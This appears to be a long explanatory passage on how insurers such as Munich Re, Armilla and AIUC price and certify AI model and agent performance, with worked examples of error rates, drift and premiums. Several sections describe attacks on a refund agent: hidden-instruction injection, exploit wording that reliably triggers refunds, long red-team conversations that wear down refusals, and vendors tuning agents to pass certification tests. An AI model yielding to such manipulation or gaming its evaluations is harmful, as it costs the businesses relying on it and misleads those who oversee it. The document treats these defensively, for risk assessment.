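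Munich Re's data scientists then review how the vendor built the model. According to Emerj, they examine where the data came from, how people labelled it, and how the model is trained, tested, monitored and retrained. They also check that the labelling will stay consistent. If engineers at one factory would call a gearbox faulty and engineers at another would pass it, the model's measured error rate depends partly on who does the checking.

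The two sides also agree on the conditions under which the guarantee applies, for example certain types of gearbox photographed under certain lighting. The vendor then has to test the model on data that represent those conditions. In this case, the model makes 200 errors on 10,000 gearboxes that engineers have already taken apart. Munich Re would look at more than the 2% average error rate, because Prosiegel's list includes stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. The error rate could be 8% on one type of gearbox, which would matter if the factory planned to make more of that type.

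Munich Re uses the review and the tests to estimate the probability of each possible error rate during the policy, and it sets the threshold based on this distribution. The vendor in the example guarantees an error rate of no more than 3%, which is one percentage point above the test result.

Berger told Emerj that the payout depends on how far performance falls short, which discourages customers from exaggerating a failure. In the example, the policy covers 50,000 decisions over a year and pays $500 for each error above 3%. An error rate of 4% would mean 2,000 errors, 500 more than the guarantee allows, so the insurer would pay $250,000.

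TWAICE, a German company that estimates the health of electric vehicle batteries without physical tests, uses a simpler formula. If an estimate is off by more than 2%, TWAICE pays the customer eight times the fee the customer paid. (Carrier Management reports that the customer receives eight times the price of the battery, a far larger sum.) If 1% of its estimates missed by that much, the payments would equal 8% of TWAICE's revenue from the guaranteed service. The insurer therefore needs to know how often such errors occur, but not what they cost a bus company.

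During the policy, the vendor logs the model's predictions and compares them with what actually happened. A customer who finds that the model has fallen short of the guarantee sends proof to the vendor. The vendor pays the customer, then claims the money back from Munich Re. Bärnreuther said that the policies last one year, so the insurer can reconsider the terms after seeing how the model performed.

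Munich Re has published no complete example with a real threshold, premium and limit. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives typical thresholds from Munich Re's partner Mosaic, such as catching at least 98% of fraudulent transactions or valuing a property within 10% of its sale price. The only indication of price comes from Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?*, in which MKIII, a start-up whose model screens loan applicants, said its lenders had paid millions of dollars for tens of millions of dollars of cover. That suggests a premium of very roughly a tenth of the limit, though other insurers provided some of the cover.

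### Estimating how often a model fails

The vendor's 10,000 tests give a precise estimate of the model's error rate on cases like those tested. If the true error rate is p and the vendor runs n independent tests, the measured rate has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.02 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.14 percentage points. The guaranteed 3% is about seven standard errors above the measured 2%, so the true rate on such cases is almost certainly below 3%.

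For a model that outputs a number, such as the bank's home valuation model, a failure has to be defined as an error larger than some tolerance. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Munich Re and Oxford, estimates how often this happens using conformal prediction. This method normally uses the model's past errors to work out how wide a range around each prediction must be to contain the true value at a target rate, such as 95% of the time. The paper instead starts with the range and estimates how often the true value will fall outside it.

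In the simplest case, estimating the failure probability only requires counting failures. Suppose the bank has 999 past sales that it didn't use to train the model, and the valuation missed the price by more than $30,000 in 30 of them. The estimated failure probability is (30 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 3.1%. Adding 1 to both numbers makes the estimate slightly cautious. Singh and colleagues prove that on average the estimate is no lower than the true failure probability, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other distribution.

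The method can also adjust for covariate shift, which here means a change in the mix of homes the bank values. Suppose the model made large errors on 18 of the 900 past sales in cities (2%) and 12 of the 99 in the countryside (about 12%). If half of next year's loans will be for rural homes, the method gives rural errors more weight, and the estimated error rate rises from 3% to about 7%.

This correction works only if similar homes still sell for about the same prices as in the past data. In a falling market they don't, which is an example of concept drift, and the bank can't find the new error rate by reweighting old sales. The past data must also include every kind of home the bank will value, because a bank can't give more weight to rural sales if it has none on record. Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to the average error over all homes, and the model could be much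 worse for some of them.

*An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to models that sort things into categories. These models usually produce a confidence figure with each decision, but the figures are often too high. If a model's confidence is 99% on decisions that are right 97% of the time, an insurer relying on that figure would expect only a third of the actual errors. The paper tests a reversed conformal method, like the one for numbers, against ways of correcting the confidence figures. Ghandwani and colleagues report that their method gives reasonable results for many models, but they have no proof that its estimates never understate the risk.

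Munich Re cites both papers when it says that it can price a model's performance risk automatically and in real time. The papers deal with the probability of failure on a given population of cases. Munich Re has not published how it turns that probability into a premium, which also has to reflect how much the probability might change after the policy starts.

### Why the price depends on drift

Let R be the gearbox model's error rate over the insured year. The insurer pays

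$500 × 50,000 × max(0, R − 0.03),

which is $25 million times the amount by which R exceeds 3%. If the only uncertainty were the luck of the draw in the tests and in the year's 50,000 decisions, the expected payout would be far less than a cent. The insurer could almost give the guarantee away.

But the factory may change a supplier, or the cameras may age. Suppose the insurer allows for this by giving R a normal distribution with mean μ = 2% and standard deviation σ. With the threshold K = 3%, and d = (K − μ)/σ, the expected payout is

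$25 million × [σφ(d) − (K − μ)(1 − Φ(d))].

Here φ(d) is the height of the standard normal curve at d, and Φ(d) is the probability of a value below d. If σ is 1 percentage point, then d is 1, φ(d) is 0.242 and 1 − Φ(d) is 0.159. The expected excess is 0.00083, and the expected payout is about $21,000. If σ is 2 points, the expected payout is about $99,000. The payouts differ only because the insurer's opinion about next year has changed, since the test results are the same in both cases.

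Running more tests would hardly help. When σ is 1 point, the sampling error from the 10,000 tests adds only about $600 to the expected payout. The choice of threshold matters much more, and it changes how sensitive the price is to drift:

| Guaranteed maximum error rate | Expected payout, σ = 1 point | Expected payout, σ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100,000 | $199,000 |
| 3% | $21,000 | $99,000 |
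| 4% | $2,100 | $42,000 |

Doubling σ doubles the expected payout at a threshold of 2%, but multiplies it by about twenty at 4%. An insurer that misestimates σ could therefore most badly misprice the guarantees that look safe because they leave a wide margin.

Stability can matter more than accuracy. A much worse model that is wrong 10% of the time, with a σ of only half a point and a guarantee of 11%, has an expected payout of about $1,100, a twentieth of the gearbox model's. This fits Michael von Gablenz's statement to the Financial Times that Munich Re will cover error rates from very low to high and reflect them in the premium. Emerj's *AI Regulation and Risk Management in 2024* likewise reports that the premium depends on the width of the tolerance, the stability of the model and the cost of a breach.

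An insurer can estimate σ from how much the error rate has varied in the past. Suppose the vendor has five annual error rates with a standard deviation of 1 point. With so few figures, a 95% confidence interval for the true σ runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 points, and the expected payout ranges from about $3,000 to $180,000. Many of Munich Re's customers are start-ups, which may not have even five years of records. Monthly figures would help with estimating ordinary fluctuations, but would be little help with rare changes that didn't happen in any of those months.

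The normal distribution is also a crude description of drift. With a σ of 2 points, it gives a 16% chance of a negative error rate. A model may instead perform steadily for years until something breaks it. If the gearbox model has a 95% chance of staying at 2% and a 5% chance of jumping to 12%, the expected payout is $112,500. Such a model would have a 77% chance of going five years without a jump, and its record would then show no sign of the risk.

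Munich Re has had several small losses from a jump of this kind. Bärnreuther described a fraud model that had learned to treat short-notice hotel bookings as a sign of fraud. During the Covid lockdowns, ordinary customers started booking at short notice. The model blocked more honest customers and missed more fraud, and its owners couldn't retrain it fast enough.

Berger described two causes of claims in 2024. In one case, a fraud model's performance fell because it happened to receive more difficult examples than it had in training. In the other, the data changed and the customer took a couple of months to restore the model. He said that no AI loss had really come from a data science team making a mistake. That is a generous reading of the second claim, since better monitoring might have let the team fix the model sooner.

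The review of the vendor's team is therefore part of the pricing. Bärnreuther said Munich Re asks how a team monitors its model and whether the team could update the model the next day if something like Covid happened again. A good answer justifies a smaller σ. But no formula determines whether an interview about retraining justifies a σ of 1 percentage point instead of 2, and in the gearbox example the difference is worth $78,000 a year.

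### What keeps the loss bounded

Munich Re's *aiSure* page describes the cover as suited to "high frequency, low severity events which in the aggregate can create significant economic loss". The gearbox model's mistakes fit this description because it makes 50,000 decisions a year and no single mistake costs much. The insurer also knows what a mistake can do, because the model only judges gearboxes and can't send money abroad or give legal advice.

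An engineer can also measure the outcome by taking a gearbox apart, so the insurer does not have to pay whenever the model disappoints the car maker. It would not pay for a fall in sales, for example, even if the car maker blamed the fall on badly inspected gearboxes.

A policy limit caps the insurer's payout in extreme cases. Without one, the insurer would owe $24.25 million if the model got every decision wrong. With a limit of $1 million, the payout stops rising once the error rate passes 7%, and the car maker bears any further loss. Under the normal distribution with σ = 2 points, this limit lowers the expected payout by only about $1,000, because error rates above 7% are rare. For the model whose error rate might jump to 12%, it cuts the expected payout from $112,500 to $50,000.

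Frequent feedback reduces the loss further because the vendor can repair the model before errors accumulate. If the gearbox model's error rate jumps from 2% to 10% and the vendor fixes it after four weeks, the average for the year is about 2.6%, and the insurer pays nothing. If the repair takes half a year, the average is 6% and the payout is $750,000. If nobody notices the problem all year, the payout is $1.75 million before the limit is applied.

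The four-week failure still costs the car maker about $150,000 in extra errors. If the parties had measured the error rate monthly, the guarantee would have paid for most of that, so the measuring period matters to the customer nearly as much as the threshold. But shorter periods contain fewer decisions, so chance affects the measured error rate more. With weekly measurement, a model with a steady 2% error rate would breach the 3% guarantee by chance about once in 80 weeks.

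### Where the guarantee breaks down

A guarantee's value to a customer depends on how closely the model's tests match the customer's conditions. A vendor may test its model on clear photographs from one modern factory and then sell it to older factories with poor lighting. The insurer can refuse to pay for a factory outside the agreed conditions, so the customer may find that the guarantee it paid for doesn't cover its factory.

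The car maker's losses can also rise while the total error rate stays the same. Suppose passing a faulty gearbox costs $1,700 and rejecting a good one costs $200. If a fifth of the errors are missed faults, the average cost is $500, as in the example. If missed faults rise to three fifths of the errors, the average cost becomes $1,100. The car maker's annual loss from errors then rises from $500,000 to $1.1 million, but the guarantee pays nothing because the total error rate is still 2%. Separate thresholds for each type of error would fix this but make the policy more complicated.

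With loans, it can also take years to find out whether a prediction was right. MKIII's model weighs more than 4,000 variables per borrower to predict whether the borrower will default. Munich Re's *Case Study* on the company says it trained the model on over 5 million loan records, but an insurer renewing the cover after one year would know little about how that year's loans will turn out. Nobody ever learns whether the applicants the model rejects would have repaid.

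The cause of a default is also hard to establish. Lucas reports that MKIII's cover pays for "excess errors" in the model but not for losses from interest rates or economic shocks. Munich Re says on its page that the cover includes losses from data drift and shifts in borrower behavior. A recession changes how borrowers behave, so the same defaults could be treated as covered or excluded. Munich Re's case study gives no method for deciding which. This cover also seems narrower than the one Berger described, under which the insurer pays once the error rate crosses the threshold, whatever the reason.

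The bank's policy has a similar problem. Munich Re says it pays if the AI "makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made". Applying that test requires knowing what a human valuer would have said about the same house. The bank could keep sending a random sample of homes to human valuers, which would also help it detect drift early, but it would lose part of the saving that made the model attractive.

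Finally, the model in use may not be the one Munich Re tested. Vendors retrain their models, and Munich Re wants them to, because retraining is the main defence against drift. But each new version could introduce errors that the old one didn't have, so the 10,000 tests lose some of their value with every update. Munich Re is therefore relying on the vendor's way of building models as much as on any one model.

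### How Munich Re has adapted the method to generative AI

Munich Re insured its first language model in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. In *Insuring Generative AI*, a February 2024 white paper on its approach, the company acknowledges that the performance of generative models is harder to measure because they take on many tasks and a good answer can take many forms. For example, two lawyers may disagree about whether a contract summary is misleading.

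Munich Re tries to make the generative system as much like an ordinary model as possible. It ties the guarantee to a single task and asks the developer to restrict what users can ask about and in what format. The parties define in advance what counts as a hallucination or as harmful content, then test the system on inputs that represent the whole permitted range. Where the data are too sensitive for such testing, as in medicine, people can check the answers continuously during use.

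Munich Re suggests comparing the model's output with an encoded representation of the expected meaning, a set of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. This allows for different phrasings of a correct answer, but a false answer can also score as similar. "You can claim the discount after you travel" and "You can't claim the discount after you travel" differ by one word, and Air Canada lost its case because its chatbot said the first when the company's policy was the second. For a chatbot that answers questions about refunds, a better metric would be whether each answer agrees with the company's rules.

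Many generative products also run on a foundation model that another company maintains and can change without notice. The white paper cites research that found GPT-4's performance got worse over time. Munich Re requires closer monitoring from developers who build on such models, and says it can pause the cover, move the guaranteed threshold, or change the fee if the underlying model gets worse.

All of these protect the insurer, but not always the customer. Suppose that after an update to the foundation model, the airline chatbot with the 97% guarantee can realistically get only 94% of answers right. If Munich Re lowers the threshold to 94%, its own risk stays about the same, but the airline has to accept twice as many wrong answers without compensation. If Munich Re pauses the guarantee, the airline loses its cover just as the risk increases. A customer who wants protection against changes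 to the foundation model should check whether the policy lets the insurer do either.

The method is harder to apply to discrimination. Berger said his team treats it as another kind of error by choosing a fairness metric and insuring the risk that the model violates it. A hiring model might have to select equally qualified men and women at rates within an agreed tolerance of each other. But according to the white paper, some fairness metrics contradict one another, and courts don't necessarily use any of them. An employer could therefore lose a class action even if its model stayed within the tolerance all year.

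For copyright, Munich Re tests how often a model's output comes too close to protected work. If this happens once in 100,000 images and a company generates a million, the insurer should expect about ten infringing images. Munich Re gives a figure of $30,000 for the fine on each, so the exposure is $300,000 plus legal costs if every copyright owner sues. However, the count depends on how similarity is measured, and a judge may disagree about which images infringe. Munich Re's researchers have also looked for ways to reduce copying, and von Gablenz says in the company's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* that changing the prompts can make generated images less similar to the training data.

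Privacy risk is even harder to estimate. The white paper proposes simulating many attacks, a form of red teaming, and using their success rate to estimate how often a model will leak personal data. But an insurer also needs to know how many attacks there will be and whether real attackers will try something the simulation left out. This problem doesn't arise when a model inspects gearboxes for quality control, because no attacker is looking for its weak points.

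In the white paper, cover for hallucinations required both a loss and a breach of the performance threshold, so one false answer like Air Canada's would not have been enough. Munich Re said then that it hoped to move from performance cover to full liability insurance as courts settled the law. Its aiSure page now lists liability for discrimination, copyright infringement, hallucinations and regulatory fines among the risks it covers, and its copyright policy pays legal costs even when infringement is only alleged. Munich Re can't price such cover from an error rate alone, because it also has to predict who will sue and what a court will award.

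## How generative systems and AI agents are tested for insurance

A model that inspects gearboxes can go wrong in two ways, each with a known cost, so an insurer can learn most of what it needs from the error rate. The error rate is less informative for an agent that talks to customers and spends money. For example, an online electronics shop might want to insure a customer service agent, a language model that reads messages, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $200 without approval. The agent has 200,000 conversations a year, and in the shop's own tests it handles 98% of conversations correctly.

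With the same 98% test score, the other 2%, or 4,000 conversations a year, could cost the shop almost any amount. If the agent unnecessarily hands those customers to a human colleague, at $5 a time, the shop loses $20,000. If a tenth of the conversations end in an $80 refund that the shop didn't owe, it loses $32,000. If one customer finds wording that reliably produces a refund and posts it online, 5,000 people might collect $200 each, for a loss of $1 million.

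The million-dollar loss is different because customers cause it deliberately, by repeatedly exploiting a weakness they have learned of in the agent. Free text is also difficult to assess because one reply can state the return period correctly but misquote the postage. The underwriter therefore needs to know separately how often the agent fails, how much a failure could cost, and whether anything about the agent should rule out cover.

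### What the underwriter asks

Trout and colleagues propose questions for insurers to put to companies that use agents. The shop might answer some of them like this:

| Question | The shop's answer | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Do customers use the agent, or only staff? | Customers | Frequency, since anyone can try to misuse it |
| Does it recommend actions or carry them out? | It pays refunds up to $200; staff approve larger ones | Severity |
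| How open-ended is its task? | Orders, returns and product advice | Frequency |
| Does it work with other agents? | Not yet | Severity, since errors can spread between agents |
| Who manages the risk, and with what powers? | An operations manager who can switch it off | Severity, through how long a failure lasts |
| What records does the shop keep? | Test logs, incident logs and version history | Whether the insurer can check the other answers |

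The agent's permissions can limit the loss more firmly than any test result. If the payment system, which is ordinary software outside the model, blocks refunds above a total of $10,000 a day, nobody can get more by persuading the agent. Even if the shop checks the totals only once a week, it can lose at most $70,000 in refunds before somebody notices. A cap of $200 per refund does little if thousands of people use the same trick.

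Requiring human approval doesn't ensure careful review. Staff have to approve refunds above $200, but they might approve 998 of every 1,000 after a glance. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often people override the agent. A low override rate could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that staff aren't reading the requests. To find out which, the underwriter could ask the shop to slip some obviously bad requests into the queue.

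Trout and colleagues also mention a "rule of two" for agents. An agent should have at most two of three powers: to read material from outsiders, to see private data, and to send messages out or make important changes. If an agent has all three, an attacker can hide an instruction in a message and have the agent pass on someone else's data. The shop's agent has all three. The shop could remove one by having staff approve every refund and message, but then it would save little by using an agent. It would be cheaper to let the agent see only the orders of the customer who has logged in. The agent would still break the rule, but an attacker could steal much less data.

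According to Trout and colleagues, some of the most useful information is about the person in charge of the agent, such as whether they can explain its main safeguards. They add that companies often fill in questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or deliberately, and that an annual form captures only one moment. Underwriters therefore need tests to assess the risk more accurately.

### Four kinds of test

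Trout and colleagues describe four, which give an underwriter different things:

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A standard set of tasks, the same for every system | A score comparable across systems | Mostly a yes-or-no decision on whether to look further |
| Performance evaluation | Cases like those the system will meet in use | A failure rate for each type of error | Frequency |
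| Red teaming | Deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave | Weaknesses, and the worst result that testers achieved | Severity |
| Chaos testing | Faults that testers introduce into one part of a larger system | How far the failure spread and what stopped it | Severity, and sometimes a yes-or-no decision |

The shop rents its language model from a large developer, and the underwriter can look up the model's benchmark scores. Trout and colleagues call benchmarks "blunt instruments", useful for sorting applications but less useful for pricing a particular system. Another shop with the same model would have the same scores, even if it had given its agent an outdated returns policy.

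A performance evaluation would catch the outdated policy. Testers build a copy of the shop's system with invented customers and no real money, then run 2,000 conversations modeled on past ones. They check what the agent did separately from what it wrote. A short program can check the refunds by comparing each payment with the shop's rules. If the agent wrongly pays 4 refunds in the 2,000 conversations, the underwriter should expect about 400 a year, costing $32,000 at $80 each. Because this estimate is based on only four errors, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about $9,000 to $82,000.

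Checking the text is harder because people read slowly. Testers often use another language model as the grader, but it makes mistakes too. Suppose the agent misstates the shop's policy in 1% of conversations, and the grader misses 10% of those errors and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations. The measured error rate is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Testers can correct for this by having people regrade a sample to measure the grader's error rates.

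Performance evaluations are much better at measuring frequent, cheap errors than rare, expensive ones. If the agent never reveals another customer's details in 2,000 independent test conversations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Over the agent's 200,000 conversations a year, that still allows 300 disclosures. To show with the same confidence that there will be no more than one a year on average, testers would need 600,000 conversations without a disclosure, three times as many as the agent has in a year.

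Red teaming looks for the expensive errors directly. Testers play customers who lie, who keep pressing after a refusal, or who send documents containing hidden instructions. Trout and colleagues recommend long conversations, because an agent that refuses a request at first may give in by the tenth message. (Developers of the largest models also test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons, but a shop's insurer has little use for those results.)

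Suppose 3 of 500 test attempts produce a refund that the shop doesn't owe. As with Munich Re's simulated privacy attacks, the underwriter can't convert this 0.6% into a frequency of loss, because they don't know how many real customers will try. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 45% chance of at least one success, and could then repeat whatever worked.

Red teaming seems to show only the least severe that the worst case could be, although Trout and colleagues say it bounds the upper end of severity. If testers get the agent to reveal one customer's address but not the whole customer list, the underwriter knows that the worst case is at least as bad as the leaked address, but a more skilled attacker may still get the list. Only a limit outside the model, such as the shop's daily cap on refunds, sets a real maximum. Trout and colleagues make a similar distinction between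 defenses. Some, such as a design called CaMeL, guarantee protection against certain attacks by keeping outsiders' text separate from the agent's instructions. Others try to recognize malicious text, and an inventive attacker can get past them. An agent with either kind might pass the same red-team test, but an agent with the first kind deserves a larger discount.

Chaos testing matters once the shop has more than one agent. The shop might add a warehouse agent that records returned parcels, and let the refund agent pay whenever a parcel comes back. Testers would then make the warehouse agent report parcels that never arrived. If the refund agent pays for 60 of them at $80 each before an alarm stops it, the fault has cost $4,800. Without an alarm, it would keep paying until it reached the $10,000 cap. An underwriter might refuse cover if nothing stopped the payments. Netflix, Amazon and Google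 developed chaos testing to make their services more reliable.

Trout and colleagues' pricing formula takes the probability of a failure from performance evaluations and uses red teaming to help estimate its severity. Both tests assess one particular system, whereas industry-wide loss records would average careful and careless companies together.

### What Armilla examines

Armilla says its underwriters set prices using a technical review of each system and data from its AI Risk Hub. Its backers include AXIS Capital, Convex and Chaucer.

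Armilla has assessed systems including the loan model of MKIII, the lending start-up that Munich Re also covers. It examined the model's performance, fairness and robustness, and measured its accuracy across different kinds of borrower. It then issued a warranty that pays for verified losses if accuracy falls below the thresholds Armilla had checked. A similar assessment of the shop's agent might check how often it pays the right refund, whether it refuses customers with poor English more often, and whether rewording a request changes the outcome.

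Armilla has also guaranteed a system built on a language model. Accend sells the system to banks and fintech companies, which use it to assess the risk of doing business with a company. In Armilla's *Accend’s Business Risk Evaluation System*, co-founder Joseph Zhou says Accend needed an independent audit quickly to bid for work with a large fintech company, and that Armilla, unlike other auditors, would guarantee the system's performance measures. Guaranteeing this system is easier than insuring the refund agent, because the system does one task and Accend's customers can measure the results.

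According to Armilla, its assessment produces a detailed internal report for the vendor, with suggested repairs, and a public report for the vendor's clients. An underwriter needs the internal report. An ordinary insurer would have to ask the vendor for it, but Armilla writes it.

Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Reuters that the company's past tests show how likely different uses of AI are to fail and what losses might follow (*Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, 2025). The tests are good evidence of how likely a failure is but weaker evidence of the losses. A test can show that a hiring model treats two groups differently, but not how many applicants will sue or what a court will award them. Armilla's records also cover only companies that agreed to be tested, which are probably more careful than average.

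### The AIUC-1 standard

Armilla assesses systems one by one, while AIUC has written a standard that any agent vendor can try to meet. In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says the company sells a certificate and an insurance product to build trust between vendors and their customers.

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements and 130 controls, according to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from AIUC and the audit firm Schellman, list three types of evidence: adversarial tests, technical controls that auditors check by reviewing code, and written policies.

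Fin, a company that sells customer service agents, describes four steps to certification in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification*. The shop would first state which agent it wants to certify, then collect evidence, go through technical testing and receive a final audit report. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes the detailed report. The certificate lasts 12 months, but the agent must pass new technical tests every quarter to keep it. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*.

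Control D001, for example, calls for technical safeguards against hallucination, such as groundedness filters, which compare a draft reply with trusted documents before the customer sees it. If the refund agent writes that customers have 90 days to return a laptop and the shop's policy says 30, the filter should block the reply. An auditor would ask for "code or configuration showing groundedness validation", according to the standard as quoted by Prediction Guard, a company that sells such filters. The filter can't help if the policy document is out of date. It also doesn't stop the agent from stating the rule correctly and then paying a refund that breaks it, so AIUC-1 requires tests for unauthorized actions as well, according to Schellman.

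Control D002 requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, the copy of the control at myctrl.tools, lists as evidence a report on the types of hallucination tested, the method, the findings and the progress of repairs, but it sets no maximum hallucination rate. Trout and colleagues, however, say that vendors must reach set scores in standardized evaluations to get the certificate. The scores matter more to an underwriter than the pass. If the limit were 2%, agents with hallucination rates of 0.1% and 1.9% would both pass, though the second would produce 19 times as many wrong answers.

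The older frameworks require much less detail. ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023, certifies that a company has a sound system for managing AI. Trout and colleagues find that it doesn't mention hallucination, and that the nearest control requires companies to define and document their own checks. The US standards agency NIST names the problem in its AI Risk Management Framework and recommends safeguards, but the framework is voluntary and NIST issues no certificate. Trout and colleagues still expect American courts to look to NIST when deciding what counts as reasonable care. An agent vendor that passes AIUC's tests could therefore still have to explain in court why it didn't follow NIST's advice.

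Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC. They disclose this, and say they compared the standards on common criteria using only the published texts.

### What ElevenLabs' certificate covers

ElevenLabs, whose customers use its platform to build voice agents for support and sales, was the first company to take out insurance based on AIUC-1. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios based on documented AI failures such as hallucinations and attacks through hidden instructions. It says the tests confirmed the agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment".

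The company did not announce how many tests the agents failed, which insurer bears the risk or how much the policy would pay. Without a failure count, an outsider can't estimate how often the agents fail. If the 5,835 tests were divided equally, each category would have about 417. Even with no failures in 417 independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for that category would be about 0.7%, or one in 140.

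The attempts aren't fully independent either. Mindgard points out that AIUC's library of more than 5,000 scenarios contains many versions of the same kinds of attack. An agent that resists one version will probably resist similar ones, so an insurer might learn little more from 417 tests than from 50 distinct ones. Mindgard sells AI testing, but this argument doesn't depend on its commercial interests.

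ElevenLabs had more than three million voice agents in use when it announced the policy, and its customers make most of the decisions about what these agents may do. If the electronics shop built its refund agent on the platform, the shop would choose the refund limit and write the returns policy. ElevenLabs says agents on its platform are up to 75% of the way to their own certificate, and that one customer certified an agent for property inquiries in four weeks. The rest of the certification probably covers much of what determines the shop's losses.

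Other companies have followed. On 18 November the accounting software company BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

### What a passed test can miss

Testers may see too little of the system. If the shop gives them only the chat window, they can read the agent's replies but not check whether a refund it promised went through. They also can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the rented model or from the shop's instructions. That difference could decide whether a claim is paid, because Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model. They acknowledge that it is often impossible to tell the two apart without proper logs. To encourage access, they propose meaningfully lower premiums for companies that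 let evaluators see more. The shop can share its own logs and code, but access to the model's internals has to come from the developer.

The security executive Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so vendors choose which agent, tools and uses the audit covers. The shop could get a certificate for a version that only answers questions, then switch on refunds. The certificate would still be genuine, but it wouldn't cover refunds, the riskiest thing the agent does. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and an insurer should do the same. He also warns that some controls under safety and society call for judgment, and that a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone.

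Companies can tune a system to the test. If the shop learns that its agent failed 40 scenarios, it can add an instruction for each and pass them all next time, even though the agent still fails when customers phrase the same requests differently. Mindgard advises companies to test continuously so that they "fail privately" before the official test. This helps find real faults, but it also lets a company rehearse. A fair retest needs scenarios the vendor has never seen. AIUC's quarterly additions help if they include new kinds of failure and not just new wording.

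AIUC and Schellman argue in the notes to their podcast episode that auditors can't turn AIUC-1 into a cheap commodity because an agent either passes thousands of adversarial tests or doesn't. A pass-or-fail result makes it harder for a lenient auditor to pass a bad agent, but the argument is weaker if a vendor can keep retaking the tests. An agent with a 30% chance of passing on each independent attempt has a 76% chance of passing at least once in four attempts, so the underwriter should ask how many attempts the vendor made.

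Finally, as with the models that Munich Re guarantees, the agent in use may not be the version that passed the tests. If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions or the developer replaces the underlying model the day after a quarterly test, the new version will have about 50,000 conversations before anyone tests it again. Quarterly testing is much better than an annual questionnaire, but three months is a long time for an agent that can spend $10,000 a day. A sensible policy would require the shop to report important changes and rerun a smaller set of tests before using the new version.

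Mindgard found nothing published on what happens when a certified agent fails a quarterly test, or on how long its owner has to repair it. The shop should settle both points before it buys cover. Trout and colleagues say that a lapsed or misrepresented certificate can give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim, as happens with security certificates in cyber insurance. If the agent failed a test in June and caused a loss in July, the shop might have lost both its certificate and its cover.

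### When the tester also arranges the cover

Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step.

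AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. If the shop's agent gave away $70,000, an ordinary auditor that had inspected it would keep its fee and usually pay nothing.

The strength of this reply depends on AIUC's share of the losses. According to Mindgard, AIUC works as an MGA, and media reports name Beazley as one of its backing insurers. AIUC's commission may rise when claims are low, but an MGA with a 20% profit commission can still gain by accepting business that loses its insurers money, as the earlier example of the careless customer showed. AIUC has not published its terms, so outsiders can't tell whether its stake is large enough.

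The reply also doesn't cover companies that get the certificate without buying the insurance, which Mindgard describes as a separate purchase. If one of their agents fails, AIUC faces no insurance claim. Its reputation would be at risk, and insurers might stop trusting the certificate if enough certified agents failed, but the same kind of risk didn't stop credit rating agencies from giving inflated ratings. Armilla has a milder form of this conflict. It assesses systems and earns money from insuring those that pass, but it doesn't accredit other firms to audit against a standard of its own.

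More outside organizations have become involved this year. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, added AIUC-1 to its public registry of certifications in June. In October the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, announced a joint assurance certification with AIUC. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) became an accredited assessor in November. The British standards body BSI audits companies' policies and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

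These organizations make it harder to fake the paperwork, but the audits that Schellman and BSI describe still leave the technical tests to AIUC. Competition between auditors could also make audits less reliable, because vendors choose their own auditor. Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used security report.

Trout and colleagues present Underwriters Laboratories as a model for AI standards. American property insurers founded it in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. It tested appliances and the insurers sold the cover, whereas AIUC does both. The insurers behind AIUC could restore some of that separation cheaply by hiring another firm to repeat a random sample of its tests. If 300 repeated tests turned up no failure that AIUC had missed, an insurer could be 95% confident that AIUC had missed failures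 in no more than about 1% of its tests. The insurer would still have to judge whether they were the right tests.

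## How test results become a premium, and how well they predict losses

Tests give an underwriter failure rates and some idea of the damage an agent can do, which the underwriter then has to turn into a price. Trout and colleagues proposed a formula for this in July 2026:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next three adjust it for what the first three may miss, and the division adds the insurer's profit.

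### The formula applied to a refund agent

Severity is the average cost of a failure. Insurers can estimate it from past claims, including claims over the same mistakes made by people. For example, a chatbot that copies copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. Public databases of AI incidents are less useful because they rarely give dollar costs. Red teaming helps insurers estimate how severe the worst cases could be.

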